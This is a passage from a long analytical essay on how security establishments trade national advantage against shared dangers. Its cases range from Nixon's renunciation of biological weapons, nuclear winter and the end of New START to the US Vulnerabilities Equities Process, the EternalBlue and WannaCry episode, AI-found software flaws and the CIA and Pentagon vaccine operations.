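Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, started the process that April by asking for a review because he expected criticism of the programmes, according to the National Security Archive. In a summary of the options, National Security Council staff judged the military value of biological weapons doubtful, whether for a first strike or for retaliation. No agency wanted to keep even the incapacitating weapons, or to continue offensive research, "except possibly JCS". The staff evidently were not sure what the Joint Chiefs wanted, whereas in 1963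 the Chiefs had raised detailed objections.

Nixon gave up biological weapons, but under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* the armed forces kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The National Security Archive's account is mistaken in saying that he also ended the offensive chemical programme. The military continued its research into defences against disease, and the CIA continued to monitor other countries' biological programmes. A U.S. Army document criticizes the ban because it "foreclosed" a reprisal in kind, but the United States could still threaten an attacker with nuclear weapons.

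The decision was unilateral, so the United States didn't ask the Soviet Union to give up its weapons in return and didn't need to check whether it had. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

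The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

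The Soviet government evidently valued biological weapons more than the American government did. Some former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating as well. That belief was false, but the treaty provided no inspectors who could have corrected it.

The deception gave Moscow a weapon that Washington no longer had, but it is hard to show that the convention caused this imbalance. Nixon had decided to give up the weapons more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and his advisers thought they had little use whatever the Soviets did. In Downs and his colleagues' terms, the convention was shallow for the United States, which had already wanted to stop, and deep for the Soviet Union, which did not obey it.

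### Nuclear winter

Countries can all face the same danger without any of them giving up a weapon because of it. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate after a nuclear war. They expected it to block so much sunlight that temperatures on land would fall far below normal for weeks or months. Harvests would fail in countries that had not fought. A large first strike might therefore destroy the country that launched it, even if the other side never fired back.

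Sagan put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads and urged the superpowers to reduce their arsenals below it. Together they had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds at the time.

Congress told the Pentagon to report on how nuclear war could affect the climate, and Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, did so in March 1985. He accepted that the effects could be serious but stressed how uncertain the science was. He saw no reason to change American policy and thought the findings made it more important to deter war, modernise American forces and develop missile defences, which the Reagan administration already wanted to do.

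Weinberger's caution had some scientific support, since other researchers soon published models with milder cooling. But uncertainty could also have been a reason to aim fewer warheads at cities, as insurance. In the classification used for the Kyoto papers, his report is closer to dismissing a trade-off than to resisting one, because he acknowledged the danger but denied that it conflicted with anything the Pentagon was doing. Lewis-Jones argues that governments will protect humanity from such a catastrophe only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security, but when Weinberger made that connection, it led him to ask for more weapons.

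The influence of nuclear winter research in Moscow is harder to judge. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the work of American and Soviet scientists on the subject had been a great stimulus to him. Under the treaty he signed with Ronald Reagan in 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 intermediate-range missiles and the United States destroyed 846, and both accepted inspections on their own soil. But Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, and the American missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes. His recollection of his motives, more than a decade later, is not enough to establish how much the research contributed.

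### A pledge about satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, producing more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, which included two Russians, had to shelter. A similar Chinese test in 2007 created about twice as many pieces. Debris in orbit endangers every country's satellites, and at high altitudes it can stay there for decades.

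Vice President Kamala Harris announced in April 2022 that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The military could keep its interceptors, test them against an empty point in space and continue to work on jamming. American forces had already shown that they could destroy a satellite, most recently in 2008 with a missile built for another purpose.

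The Pentagon had little reason to object. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had said in December 2021 that she wanted all countries to stop tests that create debris. The American armed forces relied on satellites more than any others did, so they had the most to lose from orbits crowded with debris. Compliance is also unusually easy to check, because tracking stations in several countries can detect the debris from a test.

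That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to make the same pledge. Russia and China were among the nine that voted against it. A test ban least restricts a country that has already learned what it needs from testing, as the Joint Chiefs had complained about the Soviet Union in 1963. But Russia and China had already tested successfully, and India, which abstained, had carried out its own test in 2019, so none of the three could make this objection. Russia and China probably opposed the resolution because they expected to need such weapons against American satellites and had less to gain from protecting those satellites.

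### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. These long-range weapons are the core of both arsenals. The treaty let each side inspect the other's bases, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

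New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. Russia gives a different account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which relies on the Russian state broadcaster RT. Russia says it offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but received no reply.

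The American and Russian governments have both explained the end of New START in terms of relative power. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed an American wish to use reserve nuclear capacity. Sputnik is Russian state media and the envoy was assigning blame, but the capacity exists. Each country has more than 5,000 warheads, so the treaty's limit covered less than a third of them, and some missiles can carry more warheads than they do now.

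The Trump administration says it objects to the treaty because it left out China. China has just over 600 warheads, and Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* notes that this gives it less reason to accept limits. Russia wants British and French weapons to count too. France said in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. A limit that binds only the United States and Russia would now help China catch up.

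Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement set no timetable and that Putin acknowledged it had no ambitious goals.

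A weapons cut that seems safe against one rival may be dangerous against another. Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, but that the Chinese ask whether he will cut his own by 2,000. He said that a country needs only about ten, and then that such a reduction is "a hard thing to do for me". After that cut, the United States would still have about five times as many warheads as China, but about 2,000 fewer than Russia unless Russia made the same cut.

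For years China refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts, though the Arms Control Association notes that Xi left this condition out of his statement in Shenzhen. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but Beijing declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It had similarly tied climate talks to a separate dispute a year earlier.

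Restraint on testing is also less secure than it was. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test since September 1992, but it never ratified the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, even though the Joint Chiefs supported ratifying it with a new set of safeguards. The United States now accuses China of having resumed testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the charge. If the United States responds by resuming its own tests, China could gain more from the end of the moratorium, because it has carried out far fewer tests than the roughly 1,000 the United States has and has more left to learn.

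According to an NBC report cited in Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), the Pentagon is studying a strategy that relies more on short-range nuclear weapons, which New START never limited.

### Cheap limits and costly ones

Sceptics of arms control can argue that states accept limits mainly on weapons they value little. Their best example is Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, whose usefulness his advisers doubted, while keeping the chemical weapons they still wanted. The satellite pledge fits almost as well, since it stopped a kind of test that the United States had no plans to repeat and did not restrict the missiles themselves.

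The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty does not fit the sceptics' view well. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff expected it to cause specific losses for the United States and thought the Soviet Union would lose less. Underground testing later made up for most of these losses, but a government's willingness to accept losses has to be judged by what it expected at the time. New START and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty are also hard for the sceptics to explain, because they restricted weapons that were central to both countries' war plans.

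However, those treaties don't show that either state gave up much relative power, because the same limits applied to its rival. This may be why the superpowers could agree to limit their most important missiles but not on a few inspections. Inspections would have exposed Soviet weaknesses but given the Soviets little new information about American society, which was already open.

On a more hopeful reading, governments sometimes accept a real loss because a danger threatens everyone. The test ban is the strongest evidence for this, though fear of a common danger was only part of the reason for it. Public fear of fallout had put pressure on two presidents, and Kennedy went ahead with a treaty that his generals considered a military loss. But he also hoped to hold back China, and the generals received a larger underground testing programme.

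The plans of 1946 and the response to nuclear winter are the strongest evidence against this reading. In both cases officials could see a danger to the whole world, but no state gave up a weapon because of it. The Soviet biological programme was worse, because Moscow used a treaty against a shared danger as cover for increasing that danger. Fear of catastrophe may persuade leaders to negotiate, but in these cases it did not make them accept a disadvantage they could avoid.

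The end of New START should eventually make it clearer how much the treaty restrained the United States and Russia. If neither country puts more warheads on its missiles over the next few years, the limits probably had little effect. A rapid increase on both sides would suggest that the treaty had restrained them, although each could also be reacting to China. Without inspectors at the bases, outsiders will have to rely mainly on satellite images, which show how many missile silos there are but not how many warheads are inside.

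## How do agencies weigh a secret advantage against public safety?

Arms control treaties mostly cover weapons that every party knows about, but intelligence agencies also hold weapons that work only while they stay secret. One example is a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker has had no days to fix. An agency that discovers one in widely used software can keep it secret and use it to break into a rival's computers, or it can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, including the rival. Keeping it secret leaves hospitals and banks in every country exposed to anyone else who finds it.

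The United States has a written procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that each agency has at stake.

### How the process works

The process dates from a classified 2010 policy, which the U.S. government (2015) released after a digital rights group sued for it. According to the policy, agencies previously had no common way of handling the problem. Pressure for more openness grew in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying. In November 2017, the Trump administration published a charter that Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes as a response to this pressure.

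The White House charter *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure of security flaws the default. An agency may keep a flaw secret only if the government has an "overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to object. If the agencies cannot agree, the decision goes to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets once a month and can decide by majority vote. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision at least once a year.

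Ten agencies sit on the board: the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, the Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. Military and intelligence agencies are therefore a minority, although the NSA, which is part of the Defense delegation, usually knows the most about the flaw. The health department has no permanent seat, but any agency with a stake in a case can ask to take part.

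The charter lists the questions that members should consider, in four groups:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find or obtain the flaw, and whether enough users would install a fix.
- Operations: how useful the flaw is for spying, cyber operations or police work, and whether another method would do.
- Commerce: how relations with companies would suffer if they learned that the government had known.
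- International relations: how relations with other countries would suffer if they learned the same thing.

Most of these questions concern the United States. The one about installing fixes covers American agencies, businesses and consumers. Harm to a foreign hospital matters mainly because its government might be angry to learn that Washington knew about the flaw. The charter aims to protect the core infrastructure of the internet, which benefits every country, but otherwise board members weigh the advantage to the United States against the American share of a worldwide risk.

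Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who oversaw the charter, argued that some flaws were worth keeping secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him on their use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The argument has some merit even for people who care only about public safety. An agency might use a secret flaw to discover that a foreign service is preparing to attack a power grid, and it would lose that access if it disclosed the flaw.

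Some flaws never reach the board, because an agency may have promised a foreign partner or a contractor to keep the details secret, or because the flaw may be part of an especially sensitive operation. A classified annex defines these exceptions. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid review through the terms on which it buys a tool.

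### Thirty-nine flaws

Since 2019 the law has required the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process every year. The intelligence committees of Congress get a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted, left out and disclosed, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. For the public, the law requires only an unclassified appendix giving the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to have been fixed, according to the text copied by Congress.wiki. The law also lets the director skip a year after giving notice.

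The first such appendix to become public covers fiscal year 2023, and no later figure seems to have appeared. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, released it as the Biden administration was ending. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered. It lists the number of flaws fixed as unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

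The figure of 39 disclosed flaws means little without the number that agencies kept. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws it reviewed. If the same share held for the 29 new ones, the government kept about three. If it disclosed only half, it kept another 29. Either is consistent with the appendix. The figure also doesn't show how valuable the flaws were. The 39 could mostly be flaws that intelligence agencies had no use for, in which case disclosing them would give up as little as dismantling surplus missiles.

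The ten reconsidered flaws are slightly more informative, since they suggest that the yearly review sometimes changes the outcome. But the government may have disclosed them only after someone else had found them or the target had replaced its computers.

### British and Chinese rules

Britain published a similar process in November 2018. GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest, and reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year. Its National Cyber Security Centre, whose job is defence, chairs the main committee. But the centre is part of GCHQ, so the British process has fewer outside voices than the American one. Oversight by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, partly compensates for this. The commissioner can see secret files, which provide more information than the American public can get from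 an appendix.

The Chinese government has not published a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, but its rules, in force since September 2021, require companies to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. When an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world, the company told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government.

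*Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traces how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including some with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. It shows that Chinese spies can get access to the reports, but not how often they use them.

The Chinese rules make disclosure more complicated for Washington. If the NSA tells a company about a flaw, and the company has to report it to Beijing two days later, Chinese intelligence may be able to use it before a fix is ready. The United States would then have given up a weapon and briefly handed it to a rival. If China already knows about the flaw, disclosure takes the weapon away from both countries, and the United States loses much less relative power. American officials often cannot know whether China already has the flaw.

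### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and one called the intelligence it produced "unreal". They also said that people inside the agency had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw that its hacking tool EternalBlue exploited only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later identified the hackers as North Korean. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

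The outbreak disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Some emergency departments had to turn ambulances away. A study of hospital records by Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found no increase in deaths. In June the same stolen tool helped to spread NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that got out of control. The White House estimated the damage at about 10 billion dollars.

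The agency's defenders can point out that Microsoft's fix was available for 59 days before WannaCry, and that computers with the fix were safe. But 59 days is not long, since many organisations still normally take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, according to *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a November 2026 editorial in Times Leader. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, users would have had five years. Some would still have ignored the update, but most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft supported throughout that period.

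Officials in 2012 could reasonably have thought the risk was small. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance of someone else publishing a given flaw within five years is about 25 per cent. The true risk is higher, since criminals and spies who find a flaw don't announce it. EternalBlue became dangerous because it was stolen, a risk an agency overlooks if it considers only whether rivals can find the flaw themselves.

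WannaCry shows the harm that can result when an agency keeps a vulnerability secret, but it is poor evidence of how well the 2017 charter works, because the charter did not exist yet. It is not publicly known whether the NSA ever reviewed EternalBlue under the earlier version of the process, which the government had largely neglected until 2014. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to concern about stolen American tools and the attacks that followed. The countries that suffered most from those attacks had no say in the NSA's decision to keep the vulnerability secret.

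### When AI finds the flaws

Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, think the process now needs to change. In *After the Flood* (2026), they argue that AI is about to produce a flood of newly discovered flaws. They also note that the NSA's hackers sometimes wanted to disclose a flaw because it was so dangerous, so the split between offence and defence is not always between agencies.

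Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and researchers access to a specialised AI model, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to the Times Leader editorial. The American government disclosed only 39 in 2023, although those were probably more useful to an attacker on average.

This abundance weakens the case for secrecy in two ways. An agency that gives up one flaw can find another more easily, and its rivals are more likely to find the one it keeps. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that in April the security analyst Himanshu Anand became the eleventh person in six weeks to tell an online shop about the same serious flaw. An operating system is much harder to search than an online shop, but if the yearly chance of rediscovery rose from 5.7 per cent to 50 per cent, a flaw would have a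 3 per cent chance of staying secret for five years.

But disclosure has also become riskier. Anand used a language model to turn a published fix into a working attack in half an hour, a job that used to take experts days. Users who are slow to install a fix are therefore in more danger once it comes out. In August, researchers who had used AI models, including OpenAI's, quietly reported flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* reports that the maintainers took two months to prepare a fix, that someone tried to exploit the flaws four days before it came out, and that attackers were using them in four countries within days.

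The PHP flaws also show how far the decision has moved outside government. A company found them and chose to report them, whereas the American process applies to flaws the government knows about. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan* reports that 35 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House in May 2026 for rules on sensitive discoveries by AI, including which to publish, which to share only with trusted defenders and which to keep inside government.

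A new clearinghouse makes that request more urgent. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required the Treasury to set it up, in consultation with the NSA and others, to find flaws, check them and coordinate fixes. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is now operating under the name Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon. The clause creating it is about defence and contains no rule on whether intelligence agencies may use the flaws it finds. Companies may hesitate to share their discoveries until somebody settles that question.

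### The vaccination drive in Abbottabad

The CIA had no comparable procedure in early 2011, when it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad. The agency hoped to get DNA from children in a compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. To make the drive look genuine, the team began in a poorer district, then moved on to bin Laden's neighbourhood without giving the children there their second dose. American officials have said that the drive did not produce the DNA. The Guardian revealed the operation in July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

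The Taliban used the news to claim that vaccination was a Western plot. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) compares vaccination rates among children born early enough to have had their vaccines before the revelation with rates among those born later, across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of extra support for those parties. The method cannot detect a loss of trust that was equal everywhere, so the national effect may have been larger. It also cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it, though the propaganda would have been less convincing without a real plot.

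The link to polio is less certain. Pakistan's cases fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 306 in 2014. By then militants had banned vaccinators from parts of the north-west and killed several. But the commander who announced the first ban demanded an end to American drone strikes, so vaccination might have suffered there even without the ruse.

Nobody has published a record of the CIA weighing the risk to public health, so it is unclear whether officials dismissed the risk or thought finding bin Laden justified it. The protest came afterwards from outside the government, when the deans of a dozen American schools of public health wrote to President Obama in January 2013. In May 2014 his counterterrorism adviser, Lisa Monaco, replied that the CIA had adopted a policy in August 2013 of making no operational use of vaccination programmes, their workers, or genetic material obtained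 through them.

### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

That pledge did not bind the Pentagon. In June 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had run a secret campaign during the COVID-19 pandemic to discredit Chinese aid, including masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos and told people not to trust a vaccine from the country where the virus had appeared. Elsewhere, the military spread the claim that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine, which would put off many Muslims. The campaign began in the spring of 2020 and continued several months into Biden's presidency in 2021.

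The motive was power relative to China. China had falsely suggested that the American military brought the virus to Wuhan, and American commanders feared that Beijing's gifts of medical supplies would win it influence in Southeast Asia. A senior officer involved told Reuters that they "weren't looking at this from a public health perspective", a clear example of officials dismissing a shared good as somebody else's concern.

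At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected to the campaign. They argued that a health crisis was the wrong time for it, and one recalled telling the military that it was stooping lower than the Chinese. In earlier years their opposition would probably have stopped the campaign, but in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in such operations against China and Russia. In the dispute over Kyoto, by contrast, the Pentagon had to bargain with the diplomats.

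Reuters quoted the Pentagon as saying that it uses social media to counter "malign influence attacks" and that China had started a disinformation campaign of its own. According to a letter that Reuters reported in July 2024, the department later told the Philippine government that it had made missteps in its COVID-19 messages and had since improved its oversight.

Nobody has measured how many people the campaign deterred from getting vaccinated. By June 2021 only about 2 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, but doses were scarce and Filipinos had been wary of vaccines since a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine. Sinovac's was the first COVID-19 vaccine available there, though, so anyone who refused it in early 2021 was likely to go without one.

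### Would a procedure have helped?

If the military had been required to answer questions like those in the 2017 charter, someone would have had to write down how many Filipinos depended on Sinovac, whether they had an alternative, and what would happen if the campaign became public. All three answers would have weighed against the campaign. But the charter focuses on American users, and a procedure with the same focus would have counted few of the people at risk. Officials could have followed it and still approved the operation.

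The three cases also differ in who could speak for the public. On the Equities Review Board, departments responsible for banks and power stations hear about a flaw before the decision and can vote against the intelligence agencies. The diplomats in 2020 objected in time but had no vote. In Pakistan, the people who understood vaccination learned about the operation from a newspaper. The power to delay a decision or force it up to the White House seems to matter more than the right to be consulted, but the charter grants that power only for flaws that agencies submit.

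It is much harder to say whether the American process has changed any decisions. The NSA already claimed to disclose nine in ten flaws before the charter existed, and a board that never overruled it could have produced the same 39 disclosures. The government could publish how many flaws it keeps and for how long on average, which would give a rival almost no help in finding them. If the average were five years, as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue, Congress would have good reason to ask whether the yearly reviews are serious.

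## What explains how security establishments choose?

The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for five years. Its officials may have judged the risk sensibly on what they knew, or they may have overvalued a tool that their own agency had built. It is just as hard to tell in most of the cases from climate policy and arms control, because a careful official and a biased one can write the same memo. Scholars have proposed several explanations of how security establishments choose, and disagree mainly about what would change officials' minds.

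### The case for putting power first

Many officials who protect relative power believe that shared goods depend on it. Marine Corps University's *International Relations Theory* gives the realist reason, which is that under anarchy trust is low and each state has to help itself. If so, an agreement needs a strong state to catch and punish cheats. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued similarly in 1973 that the depression of the 1930s went so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. In security the usual example is the American navy, which keeps shipping lanes open for everyone's trade, including China's.

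A government can accept all this and still give up some power, because the argument doesn't establish how much power a state needs. The United States could have cut its training flights over Texas and still patrolled the Pacific. States also don't always use their power well, as the campaign against Chinese vaccines showed. Robert Keohane argued in the 1980s that institutions can keep cooperation going after the state that built them declines. The Paris Agreement is a mixed example. It has survived two American withdrawals, but the first UN climate conference after the second withdrawal took effect ended without an overall agreement.

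Defence officials can also claim that they already provide a global public good, because deterrence prevents major wars. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and if nuclear weapons were the reason, countries without them benefited too. Whether deterrence saves lives on average depends partly on the annual chance of nuclear war, which nobody knows. To illustrate with invented figures, if the great powers would fight a war every 50 years without nuclear weapons, and each war killed 50 million people, the average toll would be a million a year. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion, deterrence would save lives on average only if the chance of such a war were below 1 in 2,000 a year, or about 5 per cent over a century.

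*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security, reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that run from negligible to more than 80 per cent. An official calculating whether deterrence is worth the risk can pick a figure from that range to support either answer. The calculation also counts the end of civilisation as only a larger death toll, which makes deterrence look better than it is.

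The fear of cheating has a better historical basis. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and secretly kept developing the weapons it banned.

Finally, officials answer to their own citizens, who can vote a government out, while foreigners cannot. A minister who gives up some of the country's strength to help people abroad is giving away something that belongs to those citizens. This is a good reason to give priority to preventing harm to citizens, but it doesn't justify ignoring shared dangers, since a nuclear winter would starve the minister's voters along with everyone else.

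If officials are cautious for these reasons, their demands should fall as checking gets easier and as the evidence of danger improves. Consistent with this, American demands for inspections in the test ban talks fell over the years. But the demands rested partly on a bad estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes, and a cautious establishment ought to have found the error sooner.

### A danger to humanity or to the nation?

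Sears first argued for a security policy that protects humankind, then asked why states don't adopt one. That question became the subject of his doctoral thesis, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). He died in a fire the following March.

The thesis builds on securitisation theory, which scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. It holds that leaders turn an issue into a security matter by persuading an audience that something it values may not survive, and that saving it justifies measures people would not normally accept. Macrosecuritisation is the same process when people come to accept that a danger threatens all of humanity. Sears calls the usual outcome macrosecuritisation failure, in which states recognise such a danger in some form but take no extraordinary action against it.

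*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstract of Sears's thesis. In it, Sears argues that no world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders may see the atomic bomb as a threat to everyone or as a threat to their own nation if a rival gets ahead. When the national view prevails, in Sears's words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

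He names three conditions that affect which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much influence the people promoting each account have at home, and what they want;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

All three were unfavourable in 1946. The wartime alliance was breaking up, and the American monopoly on the bomb was unlikely to last. Scientists campaigned for international control, but generals had more say over American weapons. Truman was only half persuaded that international control was needed, according to the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

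Sears's two other cases are the Biological Weapons Convention and artificial intelligence since 2014. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, because three conditions that can each be favourable or unfavourable give eight possible combinations. The artificial intelligence case also isn't over. Inferring which account was dominant from the outcome would also be circular, as with the k in Grieco's formula. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, so its public statements about humanity are a poor guide to what its leaders thought.

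The theory narrows down who has to agree. In another paper, Sears assessed whether eight leading states could endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI, and counted only China, Russia and the United States as great powers by that standard. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argued that once each state's survival depends on the others, the old methods of war and the balance of power no longer protect anyone. Lewis-Jones adds that the great powers' strategic cultures, their inherited ways of thinking about force, supply ready-made justifications for deterrence. On this view, officials learn the national account on the job and may never consciously choose it.

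RAND's own publications provide a current example. *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduces a September 2026 paper on superintelligence with the question of how the United States can "secure geopolitical advantage" and deal with profound uncertainty. Two years earlier, Willis and colleagues had listed unaligned AI among the dangers to human civilisation. The two pieces answered different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but a defence official reading one and a disaster planner reading the other could form quite different ideas of the problem.

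Uchaev and Kvartalnov, scholars at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, think the failures can be explained without rivalry. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), they call the existing explanations ad hoc and argue that the system of sovereign states rests on an assumption that humanity will go on indefinitely. A warning that humanity might end therefore challenges the system as well as particular policies. Officials tend to respond by "eternalising" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with for ever.

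Their second case, the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, is a useful test because the Cold War was ending and great-power rivalry was unusually weak. The resulting treaty still set no binding emissions targets, which counts somewhat against Sears. It is only weak evidence for eternalisation, though, because cutting fossil fuels was expensive and a government worried only about the cost would have done the same.

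### Why dangerous technology stays

Rendall builds on Sears but emphasizes time more. His *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of nuclear weapons to explain how a dangerous technology is adopted and then becomes very hard to remove.

When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. In the 1940s, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government, but others saw only a powerful new weapon. By the time most people accepted the danger, states had built strategies, alliances and industries around the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. While a technology is still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its effects, and by the time they do, it has become hard to control.

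The second part of Rendall's account is the "tragedy of the uncommons", which concerns dangers that rarely strike but do enormous damage when they do. The phrase plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. Few living people have experienced nuclear war, so people seldom think about it, and most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, any president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 per cent and can reasonably expect to leave office before it happens. The risk rises to 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries.

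If each generation reasons like this, it gets most of the benefit of deterrence and leaves much of the risk to its successors. Rendall doubts that the public is that calculating. In surveys during and since the Cold War, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war could well kill them, but few have called it one of their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war, unlike unemployment, as a worry for the distant future, and that they thought they could do nothing about it.

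Rendall expects climate engineering to follow the same pattern. If governments cooled the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, they might feel free to keep burning fossil fuels. If a war or pandemic later stopped the spraying, temperatures could soar. He is less sure about AI. Many people expect it to be safe once someone solves the problem of controlling it, but he points out that the solution may be partial or may not last.

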